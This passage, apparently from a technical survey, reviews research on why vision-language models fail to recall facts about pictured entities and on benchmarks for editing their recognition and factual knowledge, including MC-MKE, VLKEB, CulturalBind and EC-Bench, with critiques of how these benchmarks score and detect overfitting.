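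Another prediction is that back-patching should correct errors by making the identity available to layers it would otherwise have missed. In back-patching, the experimenter runs the model once, copies the image-token vectors from a late layer, and inserts them at an earlier layer in a second run. In *Too Late to Recall*, this corrected only 13% of the LLaVA models' errors, fewer than inserting the text-only model's outputs at random did.

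Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, found even less benefit in other models. They asked three models for an athlete's sport, a musician's instrument or a landmark's country, and excluded pictures that revealed the answer, such as a basketball player holding a ball. Back-patching raised accuracy by 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL-7B, 1.8 for Gemma 3 12B and 2.4 for Pixtral-12B. For Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3, back-patching helped more on text prompts, where late identification is not an issue, than on image prompts in over half of the settings. Back-patching worked better on other tasks, and the average gain across all five tasks was 4.6 points.

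A weak result from back-patching doesn't rule out late identification, because early layers may be unable to use vectors that a late layer produced. Nikankin and colleagues saw accuracy fall in nearly every case when they repeated the procedure. They also didn't test whether the models could name the entities, so some of the errors were probably misrecognitions that no change of timing would fix. The lack of this check may explain why Gemma 3 12B scored 80.7% when given names and 66.5% when given pictures in their test, but showed no gap in *Too Late to Recall*.

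The form of image tokens may matter as much as their timing. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak et al., 2026) compared image tokens with the vectors that words produce inside the language model when it reads full sentences. By this comparison, 68% of image tokens had an interpretable meaning, averaged over 15 models and all the layers studied. Image tokens had meaning from the first layer, where they most resembled words that the language model had already processed for about 8 to 16 layers. The meanings were mostly general, such as a building with many storeys, rather than the names of particular buildings. Still, the result suggests another reason why a picture may fail to trigger factual recall in the early MLPs. Those layers normally work on words that no layer has processed yet, and an image token that already resembles a half-processed word may not trigger the same recall.

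### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

Paraselli and colleagues studied timing differently. They gave models a false statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Tokyo", followed by the entity's name or picture and a question about it. They then measured how often the model gave the memorised fact despite the false statement. They kept only cases in which a model could name the entity and, without the false statement, recall the fact from both the name and the picture, so misrecognition, missing facts and failed access should be rare.

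Models gave the memorised answer far more often when shown a picture than when given a name. When asked which country a building is in, Gemma 3 12B gave it in 2.2% of cases with the name and 83.0% with the picture. When asked who made an artwork, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave it in 4.0% of cases with the name and 52.2% with the picture. The difference was small or absent for birth years, and Gemma 3 27B showed little difference on any question. Size alone can't explain that exception, because the larger Qwen and Ministral models still showed a difference between pictures and names.

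Their explanation again involves late identification. When the prompt contains the name, early attention links it to the false statement and suppresses the MLP layers that would recall the memorised fact. The model takes longer to identify a picture, so those layers recall the fact before the picture is connected with the statement. Three interventions support this. Disabling MLP layers at the image tokens shifted the answers towards the false statement, while disabling them at the name tokens had much less effect. Blocking attention from the name tokens to the statement restored the memorised answers. Back-patching late image tokens into the first layer made the models treat pictures nearly as they treated names.

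The result seems to contradict *Too Late to Recall*, which classed Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B as models that identify entities early. Both findings could be right if these models identify broad classes, such as those in ImageNet, early but identify a particular person or building later. It is also possible that an early layer already holds the identity in a form that a classifier can read but attention can't match with a written name. This would explain why models gave fewer memorised answers about a picture when the false statement referred to that same picture instead of a name, and why the effect weakened when the statement referred to a different picture of the same entity.

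The filter used by Paraselli and colleagues is the most informative part of their design for understanding failed access, because it kept only cases where the model could recall the fact from the picture. The evidence points to slow identification even in these cases, so slow identification doesn't always prevent recall, at least in models with extensive multimodal training.

### Detecting failed access from inside

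Ashok and colleagues turned their questions into multiple choice and tracked the probability of LLaVA-Vicuna-7B's eventual answer from layer to layer. The probability rose earlier when the answer was right. In those cases, the model's internal state was also more similar to its state when the question named the entity. Late identification would produce this pattern, but a harder question might also delay the answer for other reasons.

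A linear classifier trained on the vector at layer 20 predicted whether recall would fail with 92.6% accuracy on landmarks and 99.3% on digits, with foods and everyday objects in between. A baseline that always predicts the more common outcome would have scored 52.8% on landmarks and 81.5% on digits. On OK-VQA, a general benchmark of questions that need outside knowledge, the classifier's accuracy fell to 64.3%, against 51.3% for the baseline.

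The high scores are consistent with the poor results Vo and colleagues got when they tried to tell unrecallable facts from unknown ones, because Ashok and colleagues had already removed unknown facts and misrecognised entities. Their classifier only had to separate failed recall from successful recall. They also paired each question with five pictures of the same entity. Unless they kept all five in the same set, training or test, the classifier could partly have learned which questions the model tends to get wrong. The OK-VQA score is the better guide for an ordinary error of unknown origin.

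### Asking the model to name the entity first

If a name in the text is easier to use than a picture, the model could write the name itself before answering. Venhoff and colleagues tested this by prompting each model to describe the picture, identify the entity, recall some background and then answer. The text-only versions got a similar prompt without the steps about the picture. The table shows seven of the 14 models.

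| Model | Direct, from name | Direct, from picture | Step by step, from name | Step by step, from picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

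The gap closed for both Pixtral models and GPT-4o, and halved for LLaVA-1.5-13B. It stayed at 18 points for LLaVA-MORE-8B and grew for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which often gave less structured replies under the longer prompt. Where the method worked, it supports the diagnosis of failed access, because the model received no new information and its weights did not change. But as Min and colleagues point out, Venhoff and colleagues looked only at the final answers. Describing the picture first may also have helped some models identify the entity more reliably, in which case the prompt corrected a misrecognition.

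Paraselli and colleagues found that answering step by step did not reliably make models treat pictures like names, although the prompt required them to write down the entity's name. The difference between pictures and names in how often models gave the memorised fact remained at 27 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 31 for Ministral 3 8B. For Gemma 3 12B it fell by 11 points to 16, but only because the model gave more memorised answers when the question named the entity. Its answers about pictures barely changed. Writing the name can therefore help a model recall a fact without removing the other differences between reading a name and recognising a face.

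## Editing the recognition and the fact separately

If a model mistakes Messi for Mac Allister in a photograph, teaching it that Mac Allister plays for Inter Miami makes it name the right club, but it still misidentifies the player and has now learned a false fact. In the 2024 preprint of *MC-MKE*, Zhang and colleagues criticised earlier editing benchmarks, including MMEdit, for tests that this false edit could pass. MC-MKE specifies whether each edit should change the recognition or the fact.

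The scores for InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2 are the same in the preprint and in the version Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. Both are 2023 models with language models of 7 billion parameters. The published version adds results for LLaVA-OV, a 2024 model of the same size.

### Three kinds of edit

MC-MKE has three edit formats. A recognition edit (IE in the paper) changes the image-entity binding (i, e). A fact edit (SRO) changes the entity fact (s, r, o). A combined edit (IRO) changes the answer about the picture (i, r, o) without naming the entity. Each format has a consistency check, which is a question not included in the edit whose answer should change with it.

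| Format | What the edit teaches | Consistency question | Answer before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition edit | The player in the photo is Messi, not Mac Allister | Which club does the player in the photo play for? | Liverpool → Inter Miami |
| Fact edit | Messi plays for Inter Miami, not Liverpool | Which club does the player in the photo play for? | Liverpool → Inter Miami |
| Combined edit | After a transfer, the player in the photo plays for Inter Miami, not Liverpool | Which club does Messi play for? | Liverpool → Inter Miami |

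With e′ for the new entity and o′ for the new object, the checks are:

recognition edit: change (i, e) to (i, e′), then test (i, r, o′), where (e′, r, o′) is a fact the model already has

fact edit: change (s, r, o) to (s, r, o′), then test (i, r, o′)

combined edit: change (i, r, o) to (i, r, o′), then test (s, r, o′)

A recognition edit teaches one answer ("Messi"), while the consistency question has a different one ("Inter Miami"). After a fact edit or a combined edit, the two answers are the same, so a model can pass by repeating what it has just learned.

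Zhang and colleagues included the combined format because many datasets contain only a picture, a question and an answer. An edit based on these alone could change either which player the model recognizes in the photo or which club it associates with that player. Inter Miami has many players, so the new answer doesn't determine which one the model should recognize. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a reason, such as a transfer, which implies that the fact has changed and the identity has not. A person correcting a real error would first have to work out whether the recognition or the fact was wrong.

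In the recognition format, the false edit about Mac Allister fails on the naming question, not the consistency question, because the model gives the right club for the photo but still calls the man Mac Allister. The edit would pass in the combined format, where the consistency question is about Messi by name, because a model that had only misrecognised his photo already knew his club. To catch the false edit there, the experimenter would also have to ask who is in the photo or which club Mac Allister plays for.

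### Building the test items

Zhang and colleagues started from MQuAKE, a text-only editing benchmark that pairs facts with false replacements. For each fact, they collected pictures of the subject from Google and filtered them with CLIP. They then prepared three questions. For the fact that Germany is in Europe, the questions ask:

- which continent Germany is in, with a black image
- which country the picture shows
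- which continent the country in the picture is in

A fact was kept only if LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2 all answered all three questions correctly. The text question comes with a black image, which gives it the same input format as the other two. The black image has little effect on the answers. InstructBLIP scored 95.11% with black images, 96.53% with white ones and 94.70% with random noise.

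Zhang and colleagues also required the models to know the relevant fact about the new entity, because a model that didn't know Messi's club would fail the question about the photo even after a perfect recognition edit. This strict filter makes the consistency scores easier to interpret, since missing knowledge is an unlikely reason for a failure after a recognition edit.

The test set contains 2,884 edits: 920 recognition edits, 982 fact edits and 982 combined edits. Each edit has five unrelated questions to measure locality and five paraphrases to measure generality. Recognition and combined edits also have five other pictures of the same entity. This makes 44,118 test inputs. Zhang and colleagues grade answers by exact match against a list of accepted names, about 18 per answer on average.

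Because the models already answer correctly before editing, every edit teaches them something false. One recognition edit trains the model to identify the cover of H. G. Wells's *The Invisible Man* as *The Pilgrim's Progress*. The matching fact edit teaches it that *The Invisible Man* was written in Sanskrit.

An edit counts towards the consistency score only if it should change the answer to the consistency question. The book cover edit would not count if the question were about the book's language, since both books are in English. The paper doesn't give the number of recognition edits that remain, but it can be estimated from the scores. InstructBLIP's scores are all consistent with a denominator of 528, and the other two models' scores are consistent with a denominator of either 264 or 528. The recognition scores are therefore probably based on between 29% and 57% of the 920 edits.

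### Results of recognition edits

Fine-tuning gives the clearest comparison because Zhang and colleagues separately fine-tuned the connector, which they label "Vision", and the language model. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Model | Part tuned | Reliability | Locality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | connector | 89.57 | 0.34 | 38.07 |
| InstructBLIP | language model | 98.48 | 0.03 | 9.09 |
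| MiniGPT-v2 | connector | 98.04 | 66.43 | 16.67 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | language model | 95.76 | 0.59 | 8.71 |
| LLaVA-OV | connector | 99.67 | 83.17 | 43.56 |
| LLaVA-OV | language model | 100.00 | 0.80 | 10.61 |

After the language model was tuned, the models almost always gave the new name but answered only about one in ten consistency questions correctly. The model may still draw its facts from the old entity and have learned only to output a different name, a failure that Wu and colleagues later tested for directly. Or the tuning may have damaged the model so badly that it gives the new name in reply to almost anything. The locality scores below 1% point to the second explanation, since a single edit spoiled nearly every answer about unrelated pictures.

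Results from MEND suggest that damage is not the whole explanation. When Zhang and colleagues used MEND on InstructBLIP's language model, reliability was 88.58% and locality was 53.23%, which indicates much less collateral damage. Consistency was still only 9.46%, so the failure to carry the edit over to facts was almost the same.

Tuning the connector gave higher consistency in all three models. The InstructBLIP result is hard to interpret because the edit ruined almost all of the model's other recognition. If the model now identifies every picture as Messi, it will answer "Inter Miami" for the edited photo even though the correction failed. LLaVA-OV provides better evidence because it kept 83.17% of its unrelated answers and still reached the highest consistency of any fine-tuned model, though it failed more than half of the consistency questions.

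Edits to InstructBLIP's connector were also sensitive to wording, succeeding on only 24.10% of paraphrased naming questions, compared with 98.13% for MiniGPT-v2 and 96.39% for LLaVA-OV. A likely reason is that InstructBLIP's Q-Former processes the question along with the image, so an edit there can become tied to a particular phrasing. The connectors of the other two models process only the image.

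Editing the connector with MEND also gave higher consistency than editing the language model, with 18.37% versus 9.46% on InstructBLIP and 11.36% versus 4.54% on MiniGPT-v2. But the connector edits usually failed, with a reliability of 32.39% on InstructBLIP and 7.57% on MiniGPT-v2. Zhang and colleagues found MEND very sensitive to its training settings, especially when the part to edit is small. The consistency score includes failed edits, so it can exceed reliability, as it does here for MiniGPT-v2. The 8.71% consistency for language-model tuning is lower than the 11.36% for MEND's connector edits on MiniGPT-v2, even though those edits hardly ever worked.

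IKE, which puts the new information in the prompt, reached a consistency of 49.05% on InstructBLIP, 60.60% on MiniGPT-v2 and 40.53% on LLaVA-OV. Because the prompt identifies the person in the photo, the consistency question becomes close to an entity-explicit question, and a model can score high without connecting the face with the name. The models also often didn't use the prompt. When asked for the name, LLaVA-OV gave the new one in only 21.41% of cases. Zhang and colleagues had to leave out IKE's usual worked examples because the models accept only one image, so these scores may understate what the method can do.

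### Fact edits and overfitting

By consistency alone, fact edits look far more successful. The last column gives the consistency of combined edits for comparison.

| Model | Part tuned | Reliability, fact edits | Locality, fact edits | Consistency, fact edits | Consistency, combined edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | connector | 91.75 | 4.23 | 87.57 | 76.37 |
| InstructBLIP | language model | 99.49 | 3.95 | 90.43 | 86.46 |
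| MiniGPT-v2 | connector | 98.78 | 24.81 | 31.67 | 24.13 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | language model | 97.35 | 2.01 | 91.24 | 84.32 |
| LLaVA-OV | connector | 99.69 | 67.92 | 12.02 | 4.99 |
| LLaVA-OV | language model | 100.00 | 2.79 | 98.78 | 98.88 |

Zhang and colleagues suspect that overfitting explains much of this success. If tuning makes the model answer "Sanskrit" to nearly everything, it will also answer "Sanskrit" when asked about the language of the book in the picture, and pass. The locality of 3.95% for InstructBLIP fits this suspicion, because it means that after the edit the model could answer hardly any unrelated questions, such as one about Warren Buffett's citizenship. The suspicion also fits the same method's score of only 9.09% on the consistency check for recognition edits, which a model can't pass by repeating the taught answer.

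The wording of the questions also suggests that InstructBLIP tied the new answer to the phrasing of the edit. The edit completes the sentence "Invisible Man was written in the language of". The consistency question keeps the end of that sentence but replaces the title with "The book in the picture". The paraphrase keeps the title but rewords the rest, as "Which language was Invisible Man written in?" After connector tuning, InstructBLIP gave the new answer to 87.57% of the consistency questions but only 17.84% of the paraphrases. If tuning had changed the model's fact about the book, it should have done at least as well on the paraphrases, which name the book.

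High locality would not rule out overfitting either, as SERAC's results show. SERAC's classifier sends questions related to an edit to a second model, which in MC-MKE is the multimodal model with its language model tuned. SERAC's reliability and consistency on InstructBLIP are therefore identical to those of language-model tuning, at 99.49% and 90.43%. Its locality is 89.53% because the classifier sends most unrelated questions to the original model. The second model, which answers the questions about *The Invisible Man*, is as overfitted as it would be without the classifier.

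MC-MKE's locality questions can't expose this because they always differ from the edit in picture, entity, relation and object. After the Sanskrit edit, none of them covers the author of *The Invisible Man* or the language of another novel. Adding such questions would distinguish a model with one changed fact from one that answers "Sanskrit" whenever a question concerns books or languages.

As a different safeguard, Zhang and colleagues propose trusting a method's consistency only if it is high in all three formats. None of the methods meets this standard. IKE comes closest on InstructBLIP, with 49.05% for recognition edits, 73.73% for fact edits and 48.17% for combined edits, but on MiniGPT-v2 it reaches only about 21% for fact and combined edits. The rule is stricter than necessary for someone who already knows that the error is a wrong fact, because they need a method that changes facts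 cleanly, even if it is useless for recognition.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the two tables that it may be best to edit the visual side of the model for recognition and the language model for facts. The evidence for editing the language model is weaker, because it consists mainly of the scores that they suspect reflect overfitting.

### The parts of the model that the edits changed

None of these experiments edited a vision encoder. The "Vision" part is a Q-Former and a linear layer in InstructBLIP, and a single linear layer in MiniGPT-v2. The results suggest that changing how visual features enter the language model can improve recognition more than changing the language model's output. They provide no evidence on whether changing the features themselves would help.

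The "LLM" part is just as narrow, since Zhang and colleagues tuned only the last layer, where the model has already finished nearly all of its factual recall. A change there can easily replace "Mac Allister" with "Messi" in the answer, but it comes too late for earlier layers to recall Messi's club. The comparison is therefore between one end of the language model and the other. An edit in the early or middle layers might make the model connect the photo with Messi in time to recall facts about him, but MC-MKE's published results don't cover that case.

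### Simulated errors and real ones

Since the models began with the right answers, MC-MKE can diagnose faults in an editing method but not the cause of a model's own error. It can show that a method changes names without changing the facts that should follow from them. But if a model answers "Liverpool" for a photo of Messi, MC-MKE can't show whether the model misrecognised him or had the wrong club. Choosing the right editing format requires first testing the model with an identity probe and a question that names Messi.

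Simulated errors may also respond differently to editing than real ones. A real recognition edit teaches the model what the picture shows, so the visual evidence supports the change, whereas an MC-MKE edit contradicts the picture. For example, the cover of *The Invisible Man* displays the title and the author's name, but the edit has to make the model call it *The Pilgrim's Progress*. This could make MC-MKE harder than real correction. But it could be easier in another respect, because three older models all recognised its entities, while a model that misrecognises an obscure building may have no usable link from the image to the name.

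Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, raise a logical objection to false edits. If an experimenter teaches a model that a picture of a nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument, shows an oboe, it is unclear how the model should then label a picture of a real oboe.

Two other benchmarks from 2024 differ from MC-MKE mainly in the errors they start from and in what they test after the edit. *MIKE* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) selected entities by the opposite rule, starting with 1,500 and discarding every entity that the models could identify from any of its pictures, which left 1,103. The edits therefore teach true names for pictures that the models had failed to recognise. After the edit, the model has to name the entity in a new picture, include the name in a caption, or say whether the entity appears in a crowded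 scene. None of these tasks requires a fact about the entity, so a model could pass all of them and still give the wrong club for Messi.

*VLKEB* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), first called KEBench, does test such facts. Its edits are false, like MC-MKE's recognition edits. One relabels a picture of Messi as Cristiano Ronaldo, after which the model should say that the man plays in Saudi Arabia. This "portability" test closely resembles MC-MKE's consistency check for recognition edits. VLKEB has more of these edits, with 3,174 in its test set, and a harder locality test that uses pictures similar to the edited one. However, it has no fact edits or combined edits, and Huang and colleagues report no check that the models know the facts they are tested on.

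VLKEB's portability scores also start from a high baseline, averaging 36.80% across the five models before any editing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models predicting part of the answer correctly from the wording of the questions. MC-MKE's filter should keep its baseline near zero for the models used in the selection, because those models gave the original answer before the edit and the consistency check requires a different one.

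Huang and colleagues also found that the portability score can rise without better recognition. After the usual edit, they made a second one that taught the model the fact needed for the portability question. With SERAC, LLaVA-1.5's portability rose from 45.03% to 72.75%. In some cases, SERAC had retrieved only the second edit, so the model could copy the answer without using the new identity. Huang and colleagues call this a "cheat sheet". Like the false edit about Mac Allister, it produces the right answer about the picture without testing recognition.

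*MMKE-Bench* (2025) objects that all these benchmarks rely mainly on subject-relation-object triples, and uses free-text descriptions to cover a wider range of visual knowledge. But triples make it easier to separate misrecognition from misrecall, because the experimenter can change one term and know exactly which other answers should follow.

CulturalBind, a benchmark by Nikandrou and colleagues, combines real recognition failures with questions about facts. It covers 1,090 cultural concepts, such as instruments, dishes and festivals, which are kinds of things rather than individuals.

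| Benchmark | Errors it starts from | What the edit changes | Tests facts about the new entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMEdit | poor answers by BLIP-2 | the output text | no |
| MIKE | real failures to name an entity | image-entity binding | no |
| VLKEB | none, the edits are false | image-entity binding | yes |
| MC-MKE | none, the edits are false | binding, fact or both combined | yes, and the models know the facts |
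| CulturalBind | real failures to name a concept | link from image to concept | yes, but the models often lack the facts |

In CulturalBind, Nikandrou and colleagues edited more recent models, Qwen3-VL with 4 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 12 billion, to correct between 796 and 871 recognition errors in each. Depending on the method and model, 83.8% to 100% of the edits succeeded on the original question. When the edited models were asked for a fact about the pictured concept, accuracy was only 7.6% to 28.1%. In a sample of answers from the larger Qwen model, editing corrected 35, made 21 wrong and left 366 unchanged.

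Editing real errors in newer models therefore produces much the same pattern as in MC-MKE. The model changes the name it gives but mostly doesn't change its factual answers to match. But missing knowledge explains part of the low scores on CulturalBind. Even when the question named the concept, the unedited models answered only 32.4% to 43.1% of the factual questions correctly across the whole benchmark. A cleaner test would use only real misrecognitions for which the model can already answer the factual question when given the name. Any failure after the edit would then come from the link between the picture and the fact.

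## Checking which entity an edited model sees

In the MC-MKE tests, fine-tuning the last layer of the language model almost always produced the new name but rarely the facts that go with it. The edit may have changed only the name the model writes, not the person it recognizes in the picture. Wu and colleagues built a benchmark called EC-Bench to test this.

Wu and colleagues' running example is a photograph of Joe Biden that the model correctly identifies. The edit trains the model to answer "Donald Trump" when shown the photograph and asked for the man's full name, and by the usual measure it succeeds. But the edited model also answers "Trump" when asked in text, without the picture, "What is the full name of Biden?" The edit was meant to change the link between a picture and a person, so it should not affect a text-only question. Wu and colleagues call this failure entity identity confusion.

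### Three probes for three links

A correct edit breaks the link between the photograph and Biden, creates a link between the photograph and Trump, and leaves the two names unconnected. EC-Bench probes each link.

| Probe | Link tested | Example question after the edit | Answer that reveals a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity identity confusion | Biden and Trump | What is the full name of Biden? (no picture) | Trump |
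| Old binding persistence | photo and Biden | Which university did the person in this image graduate from? | Biden's university |
| New binding generalization | photo and Trump | In which city was the person in this image born? | any city but Trump's birthplace |

The last two probes have to be indirect because the edit trains the answer to "Who is in this image?" A model that still recognizes the man as Biden but has learned to give Biden's name as "Trump" would answer "Trump", just as a properly edited model would. Asking which university the man attended avoids this problem because the question doesn't ask for his name. A model that still identifies Biden should say the University of Delaware, and one that identifies Trump should say the University of Pennsylvania.

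The new-binding probe resembles MC-MKE's consistency check for recognition edits. When a model fails that check, the old-binding probe shows whether it gave the old entity's fact or some other answer, which the check alone doesn't show.

The benchmark contains 1,545 edits from VLKEB, and a language model, DeepSeek-Chat, wrote the questions for the first two probes. One edit relabels a picture of the actor Jack Webb as Joseph Cotten. The edit question is "Who is the actor featured in this image?", and DeepSeek inserted Webb's name to make the confusion question, "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" The old-binding question asks for the man's best-known role and has two options, A for Joe Friday (Webb's role) and B for Holly Martins (Cotten's). The 2,464 new-binding questions are open-ended and come from VLKEB's portability test. The one for this edit asks where the person died.

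### What the edits changed

Wu and colleagues edited four models from 2023 with six methods. One method edits the vision side and causes no confusion in text. Of the other five, fine-tuning, MEND and KE (Knowledge Editor) change weights in the last layers of the language model, and both MEND and KE train an auxiliary network to predict the change. SERAC stores the edit in a memory, and IKE puts it in the prompt. The table gives their scores on LLaVA-1.5, in percent.

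| Method | Edit success | Confusion | Old binding | New binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 32.4 | 26.1 | 92.2 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 |
| MEND | 99.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 38.8 |
| KE | 99.2 | 96.1 | 92.7 | 38.1 |
| SERAC | 99.6 | 75.4 | 92.2 | 48.1 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 66.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |

After fine-tuning, LLaVA gave the new name about as reliably when asked about the old entity in text as when shown the picture. MEND caused nearly as much confusion and barely changed the old-binding score. None of the three weight-editing methods raised the new-binding score above the unedited model's.

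The other three models show the same problem less uniformly. The ranges below cover the same five methods.

| Model | Confusion, unedited | Confusion, edited | Old binding, unedited | Old binding, edited | New binding, unedited | New binding, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8 | 67.5–94.2 | 73.0 | 25.7–76.9 | 38.1 | 37.0–50.2 |
| Qwen-VL | 24.7 | 53.6–92.3 | 72.6 | 25.4–72.1 | 31.7 | 30.7–55.5 |
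| mPLUG-Owl2 | 28.3 | 55.6–98.0 | 84.7 | 26.7–86.1 | 43.8 | 37.2–64.8 |

Edit success was at least 98.5% in every case except SERAC on Qwen-VL (82.9%) and KE on mPLUG-Owl2 (79.4%). If the benchmark had measured only edit success, nearly all of these edits would have looked excellent.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the edited model still recognises Biden but has learned a false link from Biden to Trump. The model uses this link when asked for a name and answers "Trump", but it doesn't need the link when asked for a university, so it gives Biden's. If they are right, the edit has not corrected the model's recognition and has added an error to its textual knowledge.

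### Why an unedited model scores 26% on confusion

An unedited LLaVA has no reason to call Jack Webb "Joseph Cotten", yet it scores 26.1% on confusion. It also scores 32.4% on edit success before any edit. The explanation is in the scoring rule in the paper's appendix. For a reference answer of L tokens, y₁ to y_L, the score on one question is

score = (1 / L) · (number of positions t at which ŷₜ = yₜ)

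where ŷₜ is the model's most likely next token after the question and the correct tokens y₁ to yₜ₋₁. The model never has to write the answer by itself. The scorer supplies the correct beginning at each step and gives credit for each token that matches.

One EC-Bench edit, for example, relabels a picture of County Tipperary as County Waterford. If the tokenizer splits the new name into "County", "Water" and "ford", an unedited model asked which Irish county County Tipperary is will probably start with "County", which matches. It gets the second token wrong, but the scorer then supplies "County Water" and the model completes it with "ford". The model scores 67% on confusion for matching two of the three tokens, even though it hasn't confused the two counties. Overlaps like this are common because Huang and colleagues paired entities that share many relations, so that a county would replace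 another county and an actor would replace another actor.

Scoring can badly inflate results when it supplies the correct tokens as the model answers and cuts the answer off at the reference length. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods on text-only models and three datasets. Average edit success was about 96% under this usual scoring, but fell to between 39% and 56% when the models received ordinary instructions, wrote their answers unaided and stopped by themselves, and a language model graded the results. The supplied tokens and the cutoff caused most of the overestimate.

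The highest confusion scores remain valid despite this objection. A three-token name with any wrong token loses at least a third of its credit, so if such names average 99.1%, at most 2.7% of them contain an error. When every token matches, a model that always picks its most likely token would also write the whole name unaided, though it might then write more.

Scores in the middle of the range need a correction. If each question is either fully confused or scores what it did before the edit, then

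confused share ≈ (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

For LLaVA this gives about 99% for fine-tuning, 96% for MEND, 95% for KE, 67% for SERAC and 55% for IKE. The lowest values are about 38%, for SERAC on Qwen-VL and KE on mPLUG-Owl2. On LLaVA, confusion is nearly universal under the three methods that change weights, and it is common under SERAC and IKE, though less common than one would infer from the raw scores of those two methods.

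### A false link or an overfitted answer

A model could also answer "Joseph Cotten" to the question about Jack Webb without connecting the two men. DeepSeek was told to change only the reference to the image in the edit question, so a model trained on "Who is the actor featured in this image?" is then asked "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" It may have learned only to answer "Joseph Cotten" to questions that begin "Who is the actor". The confusion questions are also oddly worded. "What band is Bee Gees?" contains its own answer, and nothing else in it indicates what the model should say.

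Asking about a third actor would separate the two explanations. If the edited model also answers "Joseph Cotten" to "Who is the actor Humphrey Bogart?", the mistake has nothing to do with Webb. EC-Bench has no such question, although three of its authors had helped design one for text-only editing. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) taught models false facts, such as that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft, and then asked who founded Amazon and when Microsoft was founded. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses both kinds of question to test for overfitting. The table shows the average probability that GPT-J gave to the edit's target (such as "Steve Jobs") as an answer.

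| Method | Same relation, other subject (who founded Amazon) | Same subject, other relation (when Microsoft was founded) |
|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 0.31% | 0.63% |
| Fine-tuning | 56.46% | 37.5% |
| MEND | 13.33% | 12.09% |
| ROME | 2.51% | 54.15% |

Fine-tuning spread the answer to other questions about Microsoft and to other companies. ROME, which rewrites a fact in one middle layer, kept the answer mostly to Microsoft. Both patterns are faults, but only ROME's resembles a false link between two particular entities. Fine-tuning produced the highest confusion score on LLaVA, and in text it is the method most prone to giving the same answer about everyone.

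General damage partly explains fine-tuning's score too. On LLaVA, fine-tuning preserved only 24.3% of the answers about similar pictures of other entities. MEND preserved 86.8% and still reached 97.2% confusion, so general damage can't explain its score. Its edits may instead leak to questions worded like the edited one. MEND's auxiliary network learns to leave unrelated inputs alone, but a question that shares most of its words with the edit is related to it. *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (2025) reports that MEND's safeguards fail to protect inputs that are related to the edit but distinct from it. The paper proposes penalising the editor when an edit changes the answer to the same question about a different picture. This remedy suggests that the wording of the question helps trigger the edit.

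The false-link explanation fits SERAC and IKE least well, because neither changes the original model's weights. SERAC's classifier compares a new question's wording with the stored edit's. Huang and colleagues found that it sent questions about other pictures to the second model because their wording resembled the edit. "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" would also be sent there. The old-binding question about the man's best-known role is worded quite differently. SERAC's old-binding score on LLaVA is 92.2%, the same as the unedited model's, as it would be if those questions bypassed the edit.

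With IKE, the prompt contains the edit question and its new answer, labelled as a new fact, followed by the question about Jack Webb. It doesn't include the edited picture or identify Webb as the man in it. The model therefore has no basis for connecting Webb with Cotten and presumably copies the only name the prompt gives as an answer. Copying and routing can produce confusion scores of 67% and 75%, so a high score alone is not evidence of a false link in the model's knowledge.

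The case for a false link is strongest for MEND and KE on LLaVA, which combine very high confusion with an unchanged old-binding score. Even there, part of the explanation follows from the design, because both methods edited only the last three layers (29 to 31). The earlier layers process the photograph exactly as before, so anything in them that identified the man as Biden still does. The edited layers might have learned the false link, "if this is Biden, write Trump", or they might have learned to write "Trump" whenever the question asks who someone is. Wu and colleagues also found that confusion falls when the edit moves to earlier layers. They interpret this as support for their explanation, but an edit near the output is also the most likely to overfit the answer.

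A useful test would be a question whose answer is Biden's name but whose wording shares nothing with the edit, such as who Barack Obama's vice-president was. If the edited model answers "Donald Trump", the link has affected its knowledge of Biden. If it answers "Joe Biden", the confusion depends on how the question is worded.

A successful edit can also depend on something in the picture other than the entity. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, corrected a model's answers about whether 500 pictured birds were land or water birds, then tested it on other pictures of the same species. Fine-tuning scored 85.2% overall but only 60.9% on water birds in front of water. The score of a second method, LiveEdit, rose from 83.8% to 92.4% when the researchers masked the background. These edits concerned a bird's habitat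 rather than its identity, but a new name could presumably become attached to a background in the same way, which none of EC-Bench's three probes would detect.

### What the questions about the picture measure

The old-binding scores may also be unreliable, because the answer that matches the old entity is always option A, so a model that prefers the letter A will appear to have kept the old binding. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-13B picked A nearly three times as often as expected on hard questions, though its choices on easy ones were roughly balanced. EC-Bench used the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, and its questions are meant to be easy, so the bias may be slight. Repeating the questions with the options swapped would show how much it affects the scores.

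DeepSeek also wrote each question around the old entity, with instructions to make option A highly predictable. The wording may therefore favour A even without the image. A test with a blank image would measure the size of this bias.

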